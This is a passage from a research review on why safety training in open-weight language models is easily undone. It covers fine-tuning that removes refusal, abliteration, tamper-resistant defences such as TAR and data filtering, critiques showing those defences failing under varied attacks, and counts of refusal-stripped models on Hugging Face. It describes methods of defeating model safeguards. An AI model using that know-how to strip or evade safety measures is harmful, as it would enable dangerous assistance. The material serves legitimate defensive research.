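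- **Strength** is the size of that part, relative to its size before training.
- **Drift** measures how far the refusal directions themselves have turned. The researchers compute the cone again from the partly trained model and compare. With a single direction, drift is 1 − |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between old and new.
- **Interference** is the size of the part of a training step's effect that falls within the original refusal directions, as a fraction of the whole effect.

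| Training step | Alignment | Strength | Drift | Interference | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

A drift of 0.31 is large. It corresponds to about 46 degrees if all the refusal directions turned by the same angle. The interference figures are also far above chance. The model's activity has 4,096 dimensions, and Asif and Amiri describe its cone with four directions. A random change would have about √(4/4096), or 0.03, of its size within four given directions. Interference was four times that level at the start of training and about fifteen times at the end.

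Fine-tuning also made harmful requests activate the cone's four directions less evenly. The average shares were between 0.24 and 0.26 before fine-tuning and ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 afterwards. Asif and Amiri argue that refusal is more brittle when it relies on one direction. They conclude that the loss of refusal is more specific than ordinary catastrophic forgetting, because fine-tuning displaces the structure that produces refusals.

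Several details limit what the table can support. Asif and Amiri do not name the data behind the 1,000-step run. The table's last row exactly matches their results for the most damaged of five layers under representation fine-tuning, a method that leaves the weights alone and trains small modules to edit the model's internal activity. The table therefore probably shows a worst case for one layer, not the average effect of changing weights. It also gives only one value per cell, with no spread between runs. They also used LoRA in a separate run on ten harmful examples. The same quantities moved in the same directions, and the share of harmful answers on AdvBench reached 70.5 per cent.

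The table alone does not show that the movement causes the harmful answers, because something else in training could cause both. A second run, in which Asif and Amiri penalised changes along the refusal directions, provides some evidence that it does. After 1,000 steps, drift was 0.11 and 12 per cent of answers were harmful.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three harmless datasets, covering school mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. Whichever dataset they used, the share of harmful answers on three tests was between 33 and 39.5 per cent after training. These similar results are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which the choice of harmless examples made a very large difference.

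Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose method scores training examples by their effect on the weights, followed the weights themselves as Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They built a "danger" direction by training the original model on harmful data and subtracting the old weights from the new. A "safety" direction came from further preference training on safe data in the same way. For every step t of the harmless training they then computed

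(θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

which is the distance that the weights had travelled along a direction V.

Although the data contained nothing harmful, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. A reward model's safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0 over the first 6.0 units of movement, then dropped below 1.0 as the movement slowed. A model can therefore pass a safety test after some fine-tuning on harmless data and lose most of its safety with a little more. This would help to explain why short runs on harmless data often appear to have no effect.

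### The pull of the pretraining data

These measurements show what changes but not why a behaviour learned in post-training is so easy to displace. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose as a general explanation that models have a property they call elasticity, meaning that further training tends to return a model towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They attribute this to the pretraining data vastly outweighing all the data that came later.

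The argument is based on viewing a language model as a compression program. The better the model predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An opening word with probability 0.95 takes 0.07 bits, while one with probability 0.05 takes 4.3. Minimising the training loss is the same as minimising the total number of bits. A model of limited size cannot store everything perfectly, so it achieves the lowest loss by favouring whatever makes up most of the data.

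Olmo 3's pretraining text has 5.9 trillion tokens, so a change to the model that saves 0.01 bits per token saves 59 billion bits in all. A change that helps only on the roughly 45 billion tokens of post-training text has to save 1.3 bits per token to match it.

Ji and colleagues turn this into a theorem about three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is small and stands for safety training, and D₃ is a much smaller disturbance such as later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the model fits both earlier datasets less well, and the fit to each worsens in inverse proportion to its size. Up to a constant factor,

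|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

where Δ is the increase in the divergence between the model and each dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. With Olmo 3's figures, a disturbance that raises the divergence from the pretraining data by 0.001 raises the divergence from the post-training data by about 0.13. For the safety examples alone, which are a small part of post-training, the increase would be more than 1.

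The theorem depends on several assumptions. All text consists of two tokens, 0 and 1. The model stores the probabilities of continuations exactly up to a depth that increases with its size, and stores nothing beyond that depth. The datasets do not overlap, and in each, a few answers account for most of the data, as in a Pareto distribution.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the model trains on all three datasets together. In real fine-tuning, the loss covers only the new data, so the pretraining text can influence the result only through the starting weights. The theorem describes the best compromise among the three datasets, but a further argument is needed to show that a few steps on D₃ alone lead there.

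The account predicts that behaviour will change quickly at first, then slowly as the model nears its pretrained state. It also predicts that the effect will be stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, and that models with more safety training will revert faster. Ji and colleagues report all of these patterns across models of several types and sizes. In *TamperBench*, 32- and 70-billion-parameter models also gave more harmful answers after attack than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. This is weak support, because larger models write more specific and convincing answers whether or not they revert more easily.

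One comparison by Qi, Panda and colleagues does not fully fit the spring analogy. On the same 330 requests, the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent, while the safety-trained version reached 87.9 per cent after six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples. A model that was only returning to its pretrained behaviour should have stopped near the first figure. A pretrained model has not learned to follow instructions, so it may have failed to give some harmful answers because it was unable to. Still, harmful fine-tuning teaches compliance as well as removing refusal, and the analogy explains only the removal.

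### The curvature of the training path

Springer and colleagues ask why fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data weakens refusal at all, if refusal depends on only a few directions among billions. They show that if a random update has length 1, the part of it that lies in any d given directions out of n has a squared length of about d/n. With 100 sensitive directions in a model of 7 billion weights, that is roughly one part in 70 million. The updates from fine-tuning therefore cannot behave like random ones.

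Their explanation uses the shape of the loss. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the damage to a behaviour such as refusal is approximately

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix F records how strongly the model's answers in that area respond to a change in each direction. Their theory rests on three conditions:

1. F is large in only a few directions, so refusal is fragile along those and sturdy along the rest.
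2. At the start, the gradient of the new task is almost perpendicular to the fragile directions.
3. The gradient turns as training proceeds, and it turns towards the fragile directions.

A model with only two weights shows how this works. Let a be a weight that the new task uses and s a weight on which refusal depends, both starting at zero, and let the task's loss be

L = −a − c·a·s

At the start, the gradient changes only a, so the first step leaves s unchanged. Once a has grown, raising s also lowers the loss, so training begins to raise s too. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is ½λs², it is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

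Springer and colleagues prove the general version. Under the three conditions, the movement into the fragile directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least

(γ/2)t² − εt − (terms of order t³)

where γ is the strength of the turning and ε is the small overlap at the start. The damage is at least half the square of this. They conclude that safeguards which only keep the first steps away from the fragile directions will fail as training goes on.

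The theorem's bound is positive only after t exceeds 2ε/γ, and it holds only up to some unspecified later time. The proof assumes that the original model behaves exactly as its developer intended, though Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough. It also treats training as a smooth path, while the ten-example attack took five large steps. The fourth-power result also does not apply to harmful examples, because their gradient overlaps with the fragile directions from the start. For them, the theory predicts damage that begins immediately and grows with t².

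Their experiments test parts of the theory. They estimated F for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of the answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for six of the seven datasets.

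| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
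| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

For each trained model, they computed an overlap score by putting the actual change in the weights into the formula for damage. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the harmful and bad-advice datasets from the ordinary ones. It failed to pick out the 100 chosen Alpaca examples, and with LoRA it did not track harmfulness clearly. They suspect that LoRA introduces new directions that the original F does not cover. Computing the score requires the change in the weights, so it can't be used to predict damage before the model is trained.

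Two of the LoRA runs on Llama left the rating at 1.10, just below the original 1.11, so the ratings do not support Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. On Qwen, fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems did almost as much damage as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, although Springer and colleagues found much lower overlap for ordinary datasets.

No experiment in the main paper measures the fourth-power growth, but Asif and Amiri's table allows a rough check. The share of harmful answers was 4 percentage points above its starting value after 100 steps, 10 after 200 and 16 after 400. The first doubling of training multiplied the rise by 2.5 and the second by 1.6, whereas fourth-power growth would multiply it by 16 each time. The refusal directions also drifted fastest at the beginning, whereas the theory predicts movement that starts slowly and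 speeds up. These results don't refute the theory, because it concerns the model's probabilities rather than its rate of harmful answers, and it may stop applying before step 100. The unnamed training data may also have overlapped with the refusal directions from the start. The sudden fall in safety that Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw in Qwen3-8B looks more like what the theory predicts, but there too the weights moved fastest early on.

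### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The explanations share the claim that refusal depends on a small part of what the model does, and that a training example can change that part without disturbing much else. Different explanations place it in the first few tokens of the response, in certain weights, in a few directions of activity, or in a tiny share of the training data. These can all be true at once. For example, a few directions of activity could control the choice of opening words.

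They conflict over whether the weakness is avoidable. Qi, Panda and colleagues treat it as a fault in current training that better training could reduce. Springer and colleagues call the damage structurally inevitable under their three conditions, and Ji and colleagues argue that more safety training makes a model return to its earlier behaviour faster. The models that Hsiung and colleagues built with more safety data gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning, but that result concerns where a model ends up and is little evidence of how fast it gets there. A direct test would be to count how many fine-tuning steps models with different amounts of safety training take to reach the same harmfulness rate.

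They also disagree about where fine-tuning takes the model. Ji and colleagues expect it to return to pretrained behaviour. If that meant retracing the path of safety training, the weights in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' run should have moved backwards along the safety direction, but they hardly moved along it at all. However, that direction came from extra training on a finished model, so it may differ from the path of Qwen's original safety training.

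| Explanation | Models in the main measurements | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow safety training (Qi, Panda and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | Harmful fine-tuning changes late tokens as much as opening ones |
| Drift of the refusal directions (Asif and Amiri) | Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals disappear while the directions stay in place |
| Return to pretraining (Ji and colleagues) | Several types and sizes | Larger models, or those with more pretraining data, revert no faster |
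| Curvature of the training path (Springer and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B | Damage grows much more slowly than t⁴ while the three conditions hold |

The newest named models are from the Qwen3 family, which dates from 2025, and the fine-tuning runs that researchers followed step by step used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of these measurements covers the much larger open-weight models released in 2026. Hossain and colleagues showed that refusal is still easy to remove from more recent small models, but they measured only the models' answers, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

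## Tests of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't screen other people's training data or test the copies they make, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that survive deliberate changes to the weights.

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues sought a model that resists adaptation to a harmful task but still serves its intended purpose. They hoped to raise the computing power, data and skill that an attacker would need. They saw this as a supplement to licences and access controls and did not claim to make harmful adaptation impossible. Their method used meta-learning, which trains a model according to how it will behave after further training.

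### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), using a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). They assume an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker with a large part of the computing power needed for pretraining would simply train a model without safeguards.

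TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. In one version this is refusal training. In the other it is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a finished model, here by pushing the model's internal activity on texts about the subject towards random values. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune each copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
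2. Measure how far each attacked copy has regained the restricted behaviour.
3. Measure how much ordinary ability the unattacked model has lost.
4. Adjust θ to reduce both, discard the copies and start again.

The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the repeated adjustment of θ is the outer loop, which ran 750 times for knowledge and 100 times for refusal. The objective is to find the weights that minimise

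λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, E for the average over several kinds of attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ for the importance of each part. L_TR is high when the attacked copy has regained what the safeguard should block. The other part protects ordinary ability:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

Here L_LM is the usual loss for predicting harmless text x. The second term penalises any change in the model's internal activity h from its state before the outer loop began.

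Adjusting θ requires the gradient of a loss measured after an attack. If the attack moves the weights by δ(θ), then attack(θ) = θ + δ(θ), and the exact gradient is

(I + ∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L_TR(θ + δ)

The term ∂δ/∂θ describes how the attack would change if it started from slightly different weights. Computing it requires differentiating through 64 training steps, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat δ as a constant and apply the gradient at the attacked weights, ∇L_TR(θ + δ), to the original weights.

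The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. Earlier work, including Henderson and colleagues', reversed the sign of the attacker's loss so that the attacker's training would go badly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, after which it fell again. To restrict knowledge they therefore maximised entropy,

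H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

which is highest when the model gives every candidate token v the same probability. With this change, the simulated attacker eventually made no headway at any of the 64 steps. To protect refusal they used a preference loss that favours refusals over compliant answers.

### What TAR achieved in its own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues measured restricted knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test dangerous knowledge indirectly. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. They ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks on each model. The table compares TAR with RMU, a well-known unlearning method. The last column gives the score on MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, before any attack.

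| Subject | No safeguard | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | Unrelated MMLU questions, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU cut the model's biosecurity score to 31.2 per cent, but attacks restored nearly 90 per cent of the model's original lead over guessing. The same attacks recovered only about a fifth of that lead against TAR, but the TAR models scored an average of 10.6 points lower on unrelated subjects.

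The scores after attack are averages, so they can be low even if some attacks succeed, and an attacker needs only one that works. For example, if 22 of 26 attacks left the biosecurity score at 28 per cent and the other four restored it to 70, the average would be 34.5, close to the reported figure. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR's resistance varied for LoRA-style attacks and for some learning rates that the simulated attackers had not used.

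TAR did much less for refusal. After five attacks, the share of successful harmful requests averaged 63.9 per cent for the TAR model and 72.5 per cent for Meta's original. The TAR model scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, the ten-point test of everyday answers, while the original scored 8.1. So the best evidence for TAR concerns knowledge, and is of little use for judging whether a model can be made to keep refusing requests.

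### Other safeguards trained into the weights

Other methods share TAR's aim but change the model in different ways. Vaccine trains it to keep its internal activity steady under disturbances like those fine-tuning causes. Booster penalises the model for how much a simulated harmful training step would reduce its loss on harmful answers. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer. Circuit breakers make the activity on harmful text perpendicular to what it was before, while keeping the activity on harmless text steady. SEAM trains the model so that fine-tuning on harmful data also ruins its general ability.

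### Repeating the tests with small changes

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested the models that the two teams had released, mostly with attacks that the teams had said the models could resist.

The RepNoise paper had reported that, after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful test questions. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the attack with the same code, data and judge, except that they shuffled the training data, which the original code had kept in a fixed order. The original results fell within the range of their five runs, which used different random seeds. But at two of the learning rates, the worst run gave harmfulness scores almost as high as those of the unprotected Llama-2-7b-Chat. An attacker who fails once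 can try again, and a safeguard that holds in 80 per cent of runs has only about a one-in-three chance of holding through five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

TAR also failed in some runs when Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on it with five random seeds each. Results changed sharply when they used a different implementation of the same training, slightly altered the attack's settings, or changed the fixed wording around the test questions. Changing that wording does not alter the attacked model, so if it brings back an answer, the knowledge was still there and the earlier score had measured only the model's failure to show it.

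The critique seems to have affected the TAR paper's claims. Qi, Wei and colleagues quote the paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning against 28 attackers. A later version refers to hundreds of steps and 26 attackers, cites their critique, and thanks several of the critics for discussions.

Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that such safeguards may still make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to general claims. They compare the problem with the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would apply only to a specified kind of attack, data and amount of training.

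### Defended models under a wider search

Hossain and colleagues also ran their search over attack settings on defended models, starting with five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' own developers. CRL, which builds on circuit breakers, reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.87 under its worst attack, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It did better after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 against the undefended model's 0.35.

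TAR brought the worst-case score down to 0.76, the clearest gain of the five. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight points of this 27-point drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The drop affects every honest user. It also makes the 0.76 harder to interpret, because the search allowed an attacked model to lose a tenth of its own starting ability, and the TAR model's was already low. Its answers may be less useful than those of an undefended model with the same score.

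Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences themselves on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using each defence's published settings. Under malicious attacks on both chat models, average harmfulness with Booster, CRL and two other defences was within 0.04 of the undefended average. T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine) and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

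Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack limited to 64 steps in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful. Qwen3-8B and the pretrained Llama model both had a harmfulness score of 0.56 at first. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Qwen3-8B's score dropped to 0.07, but the Llama model's dropped only to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was 0.82 or higher for every tuned defence. Booster may therefore help a provider of hosted fine-tuning, which can limit the length of training and whose customers mostly upload harmless data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train for longer and on more harmful data.

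In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Russinovich reports that attacks that preserve the model's abilities break both the TAR and SEAM defences. This matters especially for SEAM, whose only deterrent is that an attacker is meant to end up with a ruined model.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues write that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but that when other researchers attack the same kind of safeguard, the best result is resistance to only around several hundred steps. They add that safeguards that last through repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

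The two figures are in different units. A step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps in batches of 32 cover 9,600 examples, and a claim of 10,000 examples may describe about the same amount of training. TAR is easier to compare because its claim went from 5,000 steps to hundreds. Who chose the attack matters more than the units. A team that designs a defence tests it against the attacks it thought of, and, as Casper and colleagues point out, methods that train against simulated attacks each cover only a narrow class of attacks.

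Even a safeguard that did withstand several thousand steps of fine-tuning would not be much of a barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack using that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker longer.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. If the knowledge was never in the weights, removing the model's refusals does not uncover it, and an attacker has to teach it to the model.

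They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a filter flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list built from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. The strictest version of the method removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final, more selective part of the training data and kept those it classed as harmless. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

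O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology questions in WMDP. They found that always choosing the longest answer got 46 per cent of these right, so they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

In both versions, the filtered models knew much less of the restricted biology than the unfiltered one, and the researchers found no loss on unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the restricted knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about it, in runs of up to 10,000 steps that took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not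 restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before a question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers helped against this, and combining them with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers also tried to teach the model false biology, using documents written by another language model, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

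Filtering does not replace refusal. O'Brien and colleagues compare their success with two other studies in which filtering toxic or harmful text sometimes made models less robust. They suggest that the results differ because knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply need no precise knowledge. On this account, filtering can leave a model unable to answer a certain kind of question, but it will not keep the model from trying. Their own models also had no instruction training, so the experiment did not test refusals.

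It is unclear from an experiment of this scale whether filtering works for stronger models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the standard biology questions, and their models are not competitive with others of the same size. The review by Casper and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. O'Brien and Casper worked on both the experiment and the review, so the review's favourable account of filtering is not an independent check.

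O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run more. They consider getting the training data a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, so an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to write the training material. O'Brien and colleagues did not test how good that material would have to be.

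### Whether missing information slows an attacker

In October 2026, Domenic Rosati, who had earlier led the work on RepNoise, published a reply with Carbo and colleagues, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They ask whether the absence of information from a model can guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps.

They measure information as mutual information,

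I(S; θ) = H(S) − H(S | θ)

where H is uncertainty, S is the harmful data and θ the released weights. It is zero when the weights give no help in guessing which harmful data there were. A certificate would be a rule that turns this number into a minimum number of steps. Their objection is that one model can exist in many forms that behave identically and contain the same information but learn at very different speeds.

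A model with two weights shows the point. Let its output be u = a·b. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. One small training step changes the output by about

Δu ≈ −η (a² + b²) L′(u)

With a = b = 1 the factor in brackets is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1 the output is still 1, but the factor is 100.01, so the same attack moves the output about 50 times as far in its first step. In the general case, Rosati and colleagues show that if a matrix A rescales the weights without changing the loss, plain gradient descent on the rescaled model behaves like training the original with the update

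θ′ = θ − η P ∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ

Reversible rescaling does not change mutual information. A minimum number of fine-tuning steps calculated from mutual information would therefore have to hold for every rescaled form of the model, including the fastest to fine-tune, which may need very few steps.

If filtering keeps every harmful document out of training, the weights carry zero information about those documents, but only in the sense that they don't depend on that particular collection. Harmless documents may still have taught the model most of what the harmful ones would have, and the absence of harmful data puts no limit on how quickly the model can learn the rest.

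Rosati and colleagues add two constructed cases. In one, a model with a single weight trains on one harmful example among many safe ones. The final weight contains the same information about the harmful example wherever it came in the sequence, but later training dilutes the effect of an early example. If training takes 100 steps of size 0.1 and the attacker uses steps of size 0.01 until the loss falls to 0.1, recovery takes 70 steps if the harmful example came last and 81 if it came first.

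The other case concerns unlearning. Suppose a final layer outputs W·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features from earlier layers, and W is set to zero. The output is now the same for every question, so it contains no information about the answers, but the earlier layers still produce different features for different questions. If two questions have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the gradient for each question involves only its own weight, and a single step of the right size sets both weights to the correct answers.

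They also tested two of O'Brien and colleagues' own models. They rescaled some of the weights in a way that does not change the models' answers and needs no further training, then fine-tuned on the biology questions for 293 steps with three random seeds. The table gives the average final accuracy.

| Model | Steps to first reach 60% on the training data (median) | Accuracy on the training data | Accuracy on held-out data |
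|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training data, and a rescaled unfiltered model became the slowest of the four. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization" and that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. Later they limit the finding to these runs and this amount of training.

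O'Brien and colleagues could answer that they never offered a guarantee. They reported resistance to particular attacks and said that different attacks would probably do better. The mathematical result therefore refutes a guarantee nobody in this exchange gave, though it is a useful warning to anyone tempted to give one.

They could also point to the last column. On data the model had not trained on, rescaling closed 8.7 points of the 14.7-point gap between the two models as released. The remaining 6 points are about the size of the spread between seeds, so three runs are too few to show whether a real difference remains. The comparison also favours the reply, because it compares a faster form of the filtered model with the original form of the unfiltered one, and an attacker could look for a faster form of either. The formula for P holds only for plain gradient descent, whereas attackers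 often use optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, which would need a separate analysis.

The questions are also a problem, because choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full set. A model could therefore reach the filtered model's 45.3 per cent by learning how the questions are written, without learning any biology. Unless the new tests left out the guessable questions, some of the apparent recovery of knowledge may be skill at the format. O'Brien and colleagues attacked with scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, which is a much longer attack and a better test of whether a model can be taught the subject.

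The reply does more to undermine the way researchers compare defences. If simply rescaling the weights can make an unfiltered model look more resistant than a filtered one, the number of steps to recovery on a single released version depends partly on the defence and partly on how the weights happen to be scaled. A sound comparison would let the attacker choose the scaling for every model. The reply does not weaken O'Brien and colleagues' point that an attacker may struggle to obtain good training data. Rescaling adds no facts, so a model that never learned something still has to get it from the attacker's data or infer it from what it has already learned. Neither team has measured how much expert material that would take.

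### Making stripped models unreliable

In *Fool's Gold* (August 2026), Russinovich assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. He trains the model so that, once refusal is removed, its answers to dangerous requests are fluent, confident and often wrong in one critical detail. The released model still refuses these requests.

He trains against abliteration, an attack that deletes the refusal direction from the weights without any training data. Because the deletion is a simple mathematical operation, he can apply it during training, much as TAR simulates an attacker. While the direction is deleted, the loss rewards false answers. Other losses, computed on the intact model, keep its refusals and ordinary answers close to the original.

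Russinovich checked the mechanism on Qwen3-14B, using a harmless marker phrase in place of false answers. A model trained under simulated abliteration produced the phrase in 0.55 per cent of its answers when intact and in 99.98 per cent after a real attack. A model trained in the usual way produced it in 78.31 per cent of its answers when intact and in 0.14 per cent after the attack. The simulation therefore ties the behaviour to the attacked state.

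He then applied the full method to eight models from five families, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met his preset criteria, and Qwen3.5-9B did not. In those seven, a judge model found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90 per cent of the answers after abliteration, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. Attackers who know that some answers are wrong can ask many times and compare the answers. On Qwen3-14B, a method that combined 64 answers to each request rebuilt a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of requests. The figure rose to 41.7 per cent when the method included a way to check whether each detail was right. Rates were considerably higher for some of the other models.

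Few published models meet the defence's conditions. It fails if the original, undefended model is also public, so it protects only first releases. It does nothing against jailbreaks of the intact model. Russinovich also excludes attackers who fine-tune on dangerous material already known to be correct, because they have what the defence is meant to withhold. The method was built to resist abliteration, and he also tested it against reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on unverified data. He warns that safe use would need closer supervision of the false answers than he established, since an altered chemical procedure may be dangerous in a new way.

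On StrongREJECT, which doesn't check whether an answer is true, an attacked model with this defence could still score as fully compromised.

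## Modified models in circulation and developers' own tests

The experiments so far show what people can do to a released model, but not how many people do it or whether developers take this into account before they publish. Evidence on both questions comes mostly from tests by journalists and companies, and from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open weights and anyone can upload a modified copy.

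### Counting models with their refusals removed

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR published by WXXI News. The figure leaves out models whose makers removed refusals by fine-tuning instead of deleting the refusal direction. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models on the site outnumber those stripped of refusals in other ways. Casper and colleagues write that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

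By July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). That count covers a wider set of tags than NPR's, so the extra 500 may not reflect any growth since May. Both figures also depend on how uploaders tag their models. Some models that don't refuse requests carry no such tag, and one modified model can appear several times if people upload compressed copies.

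It makes little difference to someone relying on the developer's safety training whether a modified model was edited or fine-tuned. Either way, the result is a full set of weights that runs in the same software as the original but refuses far less, while the developer's published tests were run on the original. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new material and can weaken refusals by accident, whereas editing adds no knowledge and is nearly always deliberate.

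Downloads are an even weaker guide to use. The developer of a program that automates the edit told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of the Financial Times investigation, contains no independent check of either number. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of the total. One person may download the same file many times or never run it, and one downloaded copy may serve many people.

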